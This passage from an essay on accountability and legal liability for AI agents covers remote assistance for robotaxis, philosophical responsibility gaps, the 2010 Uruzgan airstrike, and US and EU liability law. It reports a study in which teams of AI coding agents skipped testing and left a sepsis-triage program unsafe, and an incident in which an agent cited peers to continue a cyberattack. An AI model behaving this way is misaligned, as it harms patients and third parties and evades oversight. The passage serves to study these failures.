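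Markey's report is more critical of Waymo's staff abroad than this evidence justifies. The main research it relies on found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the report acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The report also objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. The worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so a rule against staff abroad would not have prevented that mistake.

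Security is a separate concern and harder to dismiss. Markey argues that foreign laws may apply to an overseas centre and that hostile people could take it over. Waymo responds that it encrypts the link, limits each worker to certain tools, and designs the car to reject unsafe guidance. The last protection looks weaker after what happened in Austin.

The report recommends that policymakers ensure remote assistance meets "clear safety benchmarks" before the companies expand further, but it does not propose any benchmarks. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

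### The rules on remote staff

When Markey's report appeared in March 2026, no federal standard governed remote assistance, and companies set their own rules on delay, training and working hours. NHTSA does require them to report crashes, and its form has an entry for a remote driver, which Tesla first used after the Houston crash. NHTSA has also given Zoox an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance, with conditions on training and reporting.

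The Office of Senator Markey (2026) stated in the letter to Waymo that opened the investigation that only Florida required remote staff to be in the United States. Florida also required them to hold a driving licence, which some other states with driverless cars did not. No state or federal law explicitly required them to be sober at work, though the companies have their own policies on this. Markey's sources for these points date from 2020 and 2024, so some states may have added requirements since.

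California regulates the work more directly. Zoox's letter cites a state Department of Motor Vehicles rule on training remote staff, and Nuro reports that the department reviews its remote assistants in California and adds them to the company's permits. Texas adopted new rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The rules cover licensing, emergency response plans and fleet oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

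Regulators can also act on what the cars do, whatever the cause. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned the company's cars from its freeways in November 2026, after incidents that included an attempt to drive past a moving police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued another software recall. But a recall is an awkward remedy for a remote worker's bad advice, because the advice is not a defect in the vehicle. Software that accepts the advice without a further check might be one.

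Markey compares remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground jointly with the captain and need a federal certificate. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejects the comparison because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while his staff answer one question and move on. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules for dispatchers, but a weaker reason to require no test at all, since a one-word answer from a worker in Michigan was enough to send a car past a school bus. Requiring remote staff to pass a test for each type of question they answer would require little change at Waymo, which already certifies its staff this way.

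## Accountability gaps, tested on a 2010 airstrike

If a student had stepped out as the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, everyone involved could have blamed someone else, because the worker in Michigan had only answered a question and the car had followed the answer. An accountability gap arises when someone ought to be held accountable for a harm but nobody fairly or practically can be. Philosophers have warned for two decades that AI will create such gaps. A US airstrike in Afghanistan in 2010 is a good test of the idea. It killed civilians after analysts in Florida and a drone crew in Nevada had spent hours helping to identify the target. The people involved were not using AI agents, a general investigated the strike in detail, and much of the evidence is public.

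### What people want after a harm

Accountability is an obligation to answer to someone else for what happened. It has four parts, which are explaining, taking blame, compensating and improving, and they often fall on different people. Suppose a pharmacist phones a poisons specialist for advice, then gives a child ten times the right dose. The pharmacist can give the parents the explanation they want. If the specialist carelessly misread a table, he may deserve the blame. The hospital or its insurer pays for the harm. The hospital also has to improve, perhaps by making pharmacists read every dose back over the phone.

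Any of these can happen without the others. An insurer may pay while everyone denies fault, and a hospital may blame and sack the specialist without improving its phone procedure.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the subject a little differently. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why software led her to a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private company's system shaped the decision. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or do not act on it. The paper treats compensation mainly as one of the purposes of blame. Keeping the two apart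 is more useful here, because governments and insurers often pay without settling who was at fault.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

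1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
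4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine is too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give up such machines, so the gap will widen.

The third premise does not quite fit today's AI agents, whose models generally do not learn while they work. The argument against holding the manufacturer responsible still applies, because it requires only that the machine be unpredictable, and nobody can list in advance what a large model will do with every text it might read.

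Reachback casts more doubt on the fourth premise. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He rejects having an expert check its diagnoses, arguing that nobody would need the program if an expert were available. But a pathologist in a distant city could look at the doubtful images. This would restore control only if her opinion arrived intact and somebody acted on it.

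Matthias's argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. A person may have had full control over whether to install a machine even if they have no control over what it does at a given moment. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

### Many hands and crumple zones

Organisations can produce the same difficulty without AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson argued that officials should still be judged individually, by what they caused and by what they knew and could have chosen. He objected both to blaming whoever is at the top and to blaming the organisation as a whole. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies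 and companies produced gaps in blame long before machine learning did, though they think the opacity of AI makes those gaps worse.

People may also respond to an accountability gap by blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, she argues, the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. This mistake is easy to overlook because the gap appears to have closed once somebody has taken the blame.

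### The strike in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops were near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, waiting for daylight to search it. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were on the road a few kilometres to the north. The American captain in command could not see them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship watched the vehicles until the aircraft ran short of fuel at 5:34 a.m., and after that the captain depended on video from a Predator drone.

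The drone's crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A team at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video and typed what it saw into a chat room. The crew read the chat and spoke by radio to an air controller beside the captain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), the lead analyst in Florida was a civilian employed by a contractor, SAIC, and had no direct line to the captain. Her information could reach him only through the crew or through the command post at Kandahar, which was also in the chat.

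The fullest public reconstruction is Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which the geographer Derek Gregory based on the investigation file. The table shows the main messages passed along the chain.

| Time | What the analysts in Florida wrote | What the crew told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child near a vehicle, then two children | "Two possible children" |
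| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the vehicle | Potential use of human shields, after the crew thought they saw a scuffle in another vehicle |
| About 7:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were too far away to outflank the troops | None of this assessment |
| About 7:38 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" when the controller asked about ages |
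| Soon afterwards | Only one adolescent | Only one adolescent |

The word "possible" was added somewhere between Florida and Khod. The pilot later told investigators that the crew added it whenever they were unsure of a call. An intelligence sergeant at Bagram insisted that the children had only ever been described as "possible", but none of the early messages he read into the record contained the word.

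The reported ages changed too, partly because of the analysts. The lead analyst had switched from "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13. When the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew answered from their own view of the video without consulting her. The controller took an adolescent to be a young adult of about 15, and replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Nobody lied outright, but children who the analyst thought could be as young as 7 had come to be seen as potential fighters.

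The crew had argued with the analysts from the start. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. One analyst later complained to investigators that the crew's desire to engage targets distorted their judgement, but the pilot thought the safest course for the troops was to assume the vehicles might still be coming.

The captain's request also changed on its way to the helicopters. The captain had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal category for troops who expected a fight, but the pilots were told that the troops were already fighting and that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing on them. A later account reposted by the blog Dead Wild Roses (2015) adds that the helicopter crews were told of 21 men and three weapons but not of any adolescents or children.

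### The people who could have stopped it

The command post at Kandahar had the video on a large screen. The officer in charge during the night was a captain with three weeks in the job and little training. The three more senior officers who could have helped him were asleep. The captain made no entry in the mission log for two hours.

His replacement arrived at 7:35, was unsure whether a strike would be lawful, and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He reasoned that anyone the analysts could identify as a child in such poor footage must be quite young. He advised a show of force instead of an attack. Another unit then offered Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, and the commander at Kandahar agreed.

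The captain at Khod knew nothing of this. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a chat message to Nevada, the drone crew had to radio the air controller, and the captain had to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, he had received intelligence that he took to mean the Taliban were surrounding him, and he cleared the first pair of helicopters to attack. He told investigators that he had reported this to Kandahar beforehand. The officer on duty there said he would have stopped the strike if he had heard of it. The investigators could not settle the matter because their transcripts of the captain's reports ended at 6:50.

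At Bagram, one level higher, a colonel was pressing Kandahar to strike because he believed the vehicles were getting closer to the troops, but they were moving away. An investigator later told the colonel's night operations chief that the vehicles had been about 5.5 kilometres away when the Americans first spotted them and 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. The video showed the direction of travel in one corner, and the colonel admitted that he had missed it.

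The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) gives the official count as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Other reports put the dead at 15 or more.

### What the investigation found

Army Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The command posts had failed to analyse what they were seeing, and then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties. McHale found that the captain did not clearly understand who was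 in the vehicles or where they were going, but credited him with "tactical patience" for holding back for hours.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. The military described the reprimands as administrative, though the *Los Angeles Times* notes that such a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal ordered new training and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged problems in communication, experience and decision-making, and attributed them to both ground and air units. The United States made condolence payments to the injured and to the families of the dead.

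The public explanation came more slowly. The military released a redacted report in May 2010. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) made the crew's conversations public in April 2011, after the *Los Angeles Times* had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The investigation file followed a month later in 28 parts, which are online in the ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011).

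### A gap, or accountability that nobody used?

The Uruzgan strike was not a true accountability gap by Thompson's test. The crew had the analysts' warnings and could have passed them on word for word. The senior officers at Kandahar had left their least experienced colleague in charge during the most dangerous hours. The captain at Khod knew less than any of them, but he knew he could not see the people he was about to attack. Each of these people had a duty, enough control to carry it out, and a superior who could demand an explanation. Matthias's first premise holds for all of them.

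McHale also did not turn the nearest human into a crumple zone. The obvious candidate was the captain, who gave the order, but McHale's report placed much of the fault on the people who had supplied the captain with information. One could reasonably think a reprimand too light a penalty for a share in so many deaths, but that is an objection to how McChrystal used his powers, and it assumes that he had them.

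The arrangement could have left an accountability gap. US law reserves the decision to use force to the military chain of command, or to authorised civilian officials in the case of the CIA, and civilians were not subject to the code under which the military can court-martial its own members. If the SAIC analyst had caused the deaths by a reckless mistake, her military superiors could not have punished her as they could a lieutenant. The Army's special operations command worried that a contractor might instead be too cautious, avoiding a definite judgement for fear of legal or commercial trouble. McHale rejected that concern in her case and found that nothing the analysts did or failed to do had made the strike more likely.

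Improvement has the most mixed record. McHale wanted the military to drop "military-aged male" because it implied that every grown man was a fighter. McChrystal agreed, over objections from senior Special Forces officers, but the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013. In 2011 a mistaken drone strike killed American troops in Helmand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, the Marines and airmen involved were spread over four sites, with the crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana.

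A later strike looks more like a gap in blame. On 29 August 2021 a US strike cell in Qatar mistook an aid worker in Kabul for a terrorist and killed ten civilians with a missile. Janes reports that the Air Force's inspector general found flawed interpretation of the intelligence but "no violation of law". The campaign group Article 36 (2022) uses the Uruzgan strike to attack the assumption behind such findings, that civilian deaths are regrettable but acceptable if the attack was lawful. A lawful mistake may still be careless, so a legal finding cannot by itself establish that nobody deserved blame.

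### A model in Florida and an agent in Nevada

Suppose the military had replaced the analysts with a model that interprets video, and the drone crew with an AI agent that flew the drone, consulted the model and briefed the air controller. Suppose also that the model had produced the same warnings as the analysts, and the agent had changed them in the same ways the crew did.

| Part of accountability | What happened in 2010 | With a model and an agent |
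|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Transcripts and sworn interviews traced how the warnings changed | Logs could trace the changes more exactly, and investigators could replay the video; neither system could testify about its reasons |
| Deserving blame | The drone crew, the command posts and possibly others | Only people: the commanders, and those who built, tested or approved the system |
| Paying | The US government made condolence payments | The government could pay as before |
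| Improving | Reprimands, retraining and changes of vocabulary | The developer could correct every copy at once, but the unit could not do so itself |

Three of the four parts still work fairly well if the audit trail is good. Explanation might even improve, because investigators could run the agent a hundred times on the analysts' original messages and count how often it changed "child" to "possible child", which they couldn't do with a pilot.

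Blame is harder to assign, because an agent cannot deserve a reprimand, so the finding against the crew has no direct equivalent. But suppose tests before deployment had shown that the agent left out 3 in every 100 warnings about children. If it then received 200 such warnings, and each omission was independent of the rest, the chance of at least one omission would be 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. Whoever approved the agent could not have known which warning it would leave out, but should have expected it to leave out at least one. If nobody had run the tests, whoever approved the agent would be at fault for not knowing the risk.

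Matthias rejects this reply because he thinks a statistic about how often a machine performs well does not rule out errors, and so does not answer the question of responsibility. He is right that such a statistic cannot make anyone responsible for choosing a particular error. But people are routinely blamed for risks as well as for choices. We blame a haulier who sends out lorries with worn brakes, even though he does not know which one will crash.

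The objection fails in one remaining case. Suppose human crews had been losing 10 warnings in every 100, the military had tested the agent thoroughly, and no safer option existed. Approving the agent would then have been the right decision, and if it lost a warning and a child died, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Matthias's example of an ordinary accident is a technician who steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss. Similarly, if the military explains the child's death, compensates the family and corrects the agent, it has answered for the harm, and the absence of a culprit does not create an accountability gap.

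The captain would be in a worse position than he was in 2010. An investigator under pressure to name somebody would have no crew to criticise and would find the captain's signature on the order. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention the worry that people will seek a scapegoat when they cannot direct their anger at a legitimate target.

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think the idea of a gap is a mistake. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no "techno-responsibility gap", because holding someone responsible covers a range of practices, most of which remain possible when there is no person to blame. We can still demand reasons from those who design and use a system, and insist that they change it. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged believers in the gap to specify exactly when one arises and explain why it would matter. The sceptics' main argument is that somebody decided to use the system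 and can answer for that decision.

This is convincing for explanation, payment and improvement, and the haulier example shows that it often works for blame too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call such views "deflationism" and reply that deflationists underestimate other gaps, especially in the accountability of designers and in active responsibility. Their reply has force in practice. The "somebody" who decided to deploy a system may be a procurement office, a software company, a general and a safety board, each of which approved one piece, so the problem of many hands returns at deployment.

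The sceptics also show only that someone can answer for a decision afterwards. Many people at Kandahar were able to answer for theirs, and did. But the passengers in the three vehicles needed someone who believed, before the strike, that he or she was responsible for dealing with the warnings about children.

### Agents that leave safety to one another

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In experiments in the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents with no hostile instructions or conflicting goals.

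In the main experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The models had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

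Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases the programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote them than when one agent did. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models.

Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, or to attempt a repair when they did notice. The table compares each arrangement with the ordinary team, averaged over all five models. The last column shows how much of the improvement disappears after statistically controlling for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

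| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making each coder more cautious about its own piece. Using both the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy.

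Three plausible alternatives did not reliably close the gap. The first was to have reviewers check each piece of work, which failed even when they were told to look for dangers to the whole system. The second was to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and free to fix any file. The third was to require coders to report any concern to the manager. The second failure is the most informative because those coders had the same permission as the safety lead. The only difference was that no coder knew the job belonged to it in particular.

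The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but incomplete. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Checking and safety were correlated, but the statistics cannot fully rule out some other cause of both. All the models tested were from Anthropic. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the teams again did worse, but differences in checking clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

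Shared work can weaken restraint in other ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

The analysts in Florida did something close to what the failed rule in the sepsis experiment required, which was to report concerns to a manager. They rightly raised their doubts with the crew, but had no power to do more. The equivalent of a safety lead would have been one person who could see both the analysts' messages and the crew's radio reports, and who had the authority to correct the difference or hold the strike. In a system of AI agents, software can do much of that job, for example by comparing an adviser's reply with the agent's summary of it and stopping the task if the summary leaves out a warning. But a lead agent cannot deserve blame or compensate anyone,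 so the firm must also appoint a person above it. That person needs a working way to stop the agents and enough time to use it, or he or she would be blamed for failures without having been able to prevent them.

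## Legal liability when the help comes from another company

Nearly everyone who helped identify the target in Uruzgan worked for the US government or its contractors, and the government paid the victims' families. An AI agent may get help from several unrelated companies, so anyone it injures must first work out whom to sue.

Suppose a firm maintains swimming pools for hotels, and its AI agent controls the chemical dosing. The agent detects contaminated water in one pool. It asks another company's model how much chlorine to add, and a paid water chemist how long the pool must stay closed. The model recommends three times the right dose. The chemist, who does not know the dose, says four hours, which would be right for a normal dose. The agent adds the chlorine and reopens the pool four hours later. A hotel guest suffers lung damage that costs her $400,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

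Neither answer alone would have hurt her. The large dose would have been harmless if the pool had stayed closed for a day, and closing it for four hours would have been enough after a normal dose.

### Whom the guest could sue

She cannot sue the AI agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. That leaves five main candidates.

| Possible defendant | Likely defence | The guest's best reply |
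|---|---|---|
| Maintenance firm | It relied on two specialist sources, and neither gave a warning | It let software reopen the pool without measuring the chlorine |
| Model provider | It supplied text, and its terms told customers to check important answers | It sold answers knowing that AI agents would act on them |
| Chemist | Her answer was right for the question she received | A careful chemist would have asked about the dose |
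| Agency that employs the chemist | She was working for the firm when she answered | It trained and paid her and decided how she worked |
| Hotel | It hired a competent contractor | It owed its guests a safe pool, whoever maintained it |

If another company built the agent, the guest could sue that company too.

In a US negligence claim, the guest must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. Her case against the firm is strong because the firm could have measured the chlorine in a few minutes, so there is no accountability gap. It is harder to determine how much the other parties owe, which matters to the guest if the firm can't pay, and otherwise to the firm.

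### Subagents

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The pool agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and its requests count as the firm's own.

A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for its principal, the party it serves. The agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the firm acts as the hotel's agent in running the pool and appoints the chemist as a subagent. If the hotel has to compensate the guest, the firm cannot avoid the hotel's claim by blaming the chemist.

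This depends on consent that may never have existed. The hotel's contract might allow "subcontractors" even though nobody considered that software would pick a chemist from a list. She may not know which hotel she is helping. The model provider fits this arrangement even less well, because it answers millions of callers on standard terms and hasn't agreed to act under anyone's control. A court would probably treat it as an independent supplier.

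It is also hard to tell who has control. Surapani and colleagues point out that the software that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the system that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all belong to different entities. The doctrine also suits delegation better than reachback, because a subagent takes over part of the work.

### The borrowed expert

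An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. When one employer lends a worker to another, the borrowed-servant rule determines which employer is liable. The traditional test is which one had the right to control the act that caused the harm.

In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), a longshoreman was loading a ship when a winch operator lowered a load too early and injured him. Standard Oil employed the winch operator, but a man working for the loading contractor signalled when to hoist and lower. Standard Oil argued that its operator had become the contractor's servant. The US Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the signals gave the operator information, not orders, and that following them showed "cooperation rather than subordination".

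The same reasoning suggests that the chemist remained the agency's employee. The firm's agent told her what information it needed, as the signalman told the winch operator when the load was ready, and she used her own expertise to answer. But suppose the firm's software gave her two minutes to answer, accepted only a number, and didn't let her ask questions. A supervisor who imposed those limits in person would be controlling how she worked. Here the limits may have come from the firm, the agency, or a software company that designed the form for both.

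The modern Restatement puts more weight on which employer was better placed to prevent the injury. The agency could have trained its chemists to insist on knowing the dose, and the firm could have included the dose in the request. If the form had no room for questions, I would expect the firm to bear more of the liability, because training the chemists would not have helped much.

### Duties of a consulted physician

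Courts have long had to decide whether a doctor who advises a colleague owes a duty to a patient she never meets. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), an Illinois appeals court held that a specialist who gave an informal opinion by telephone owed no duty to the child being treated. The court feared that doctors would stop helping one another if such advice created a duty.

The Minnesota Supreme Court took a broader view in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner telephoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient, and by her account he said the patient did not need to come in. The patient died of an infection three days later. The court held that the doctor could owe the patient a duty even though he had never treated her, because he could foresee that the nurse would rely on his decision.

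The chemist looks more like the Minnesota doctor. She was paid, and she knew her answer would determine when people went back into the water. She may not have known that software would act on it immediately, with no employee to notice a missing fact. The firm could remove that doubt by stating in every request that an automated system will act on the reply.

Foreseeability is harder to establish for the model provider. The prompt may have described the pool and the swimmers in detail, but nobody at the company read it. A court would have to decide whether the provider's general knowledge that customers use its model for such tasks is enough.

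### US law in December 2026

No federal statute settles who pays when an AI agent causes an injury. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules, although few precedents show how it applies to AI agents. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns of acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Hacking is the clearest example, because the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent. A negligence claim over harm caused by the guest avoids that problem because negligence requires no intent.

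US courts held firms responsible for what their computers did long before language models existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court enforced a lapsed car insurance policy that the insurer's computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer follows its programmers' directions. That reasoning applies less well to language models, but a firm that uses one has still chosen to let it act on the firm's behalf. In the best-known chatbot ruling, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both cases concerned money, not physical injury.

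Two more recent rulings bear on outside suppliers:

- In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the maker of software that screened candidates for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent under discrimination law, because its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.
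- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for some claims about its design. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Both were early rulings on whether claims could go ahead, so neither establishes that a supplier is liable. The model provider could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which mushroom hunters fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia. The appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it contrasted those ideas with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. A chlorine dose calculated for one pool on one night seems closer to a chart than to the ideas in a book.

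The most relevant of several proposals before Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which is not law. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

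On that description, the clause might not cover the company that made the mistake. The model that runs the firm's agent took the action when it added chlorine and reopened the pool, while the outside model only gave advice. The developer of the agent's model might then have to pay for an error in the outside model. Congress could avoid this by saying whether advice counts as an action when another AI system acts on it.

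Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The RISE Act of 2025 would instead give developers conditional immunity while preserving malpractice standards for doctors, engineers and other "learned professionals", according to VentureBeat. More of the guest's claim could then fall on the firm, and on the chemist if she belonged to such a profession.

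### EU law in December 2026

If the hotel were in Spain, two EU laws would matter. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and authorities enforce it mainly with fines. It gives the guest no right to compensation.

Its strictest duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The table shows the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as some machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

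| Role | Who has it here | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Whoever developed the agent, possibly the firm | Manage risks, test the system, document it and design it for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The firm | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
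| Component supplier | The outside model's provider | Agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The outside model's provider | Document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |

An agent that dosed a town's drinking water would probably be high-risk, but one that dosed a hotel pool would probably fall outside the list, so only the last row would apply. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act imposes further duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models because of the models' capabilities and computing power, whatever customers use them for.

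The revised Product Liability Directive offers the guest much more. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Under the new directive, software is a product, and a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

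An outside model can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer authorised the connection. If the defect lies in the model, the guest can claim the full amount from either the model's provider or the agent's manufacturer. The chemist's mistake does not reduce what either company owes her.

Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can also order the provider to disclose relevant records. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, so a breach of the AI Act could help her prove the defect.

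The directive does not cover the chemist, because her advice is a service, so the guest would have to prove under Spanish law that she was negligent. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in some claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

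### How contracts move the loss

The contracts between these companies do not limit what the guest can claim, because she never agreed to them, but they determine who bears the loss once she has been paid.

Suppose a US court finds the firm 50% at fault, the model provider 30% and the chemist 20%. The provider's terms cap its liability at the fees the firm paid over the past year, which came to $6,000. Such caps are common for online services. Suppose also that state law lets the guest collect the full $400,000 from the firm and lets the firm then recover the others' shares from them.

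| Terms between the firm and the provider | Firm's final cost | Provider's final cost | Agency's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Provider's liability capped at $6,000 | $314,000 | $6,000 | $80,000 |
| Firm must indemnify the provider | $320,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

With only the cap, the result depends on whom the guest sues. If she collected $120,000 directly from the provider, the cap would not protect it, because the cap limits only what the provider owes the firm. The indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, lets the provider recover that money from the firm.

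Terms of use can shift more of the loss to the firm. If they prohibit safety decisions without a qualified person's review, the provider will argue that the firm misused the model, because the chemist was qualified but reviewed only the closing time. A firm should therefore build such conditions into its software, because an agent without access to the contract will not otherwise comply with it.

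A customer that spends $6,000 a year has little power to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, has drafted a model state law that would void business contracts shifting a frontier developer's liability onto others. The law would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's final share based on its contribution to the harm. The provider would then pay its $120,000 but would probably charge all its customers more, including those with no dangerous uses.

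### Liability firebreaks

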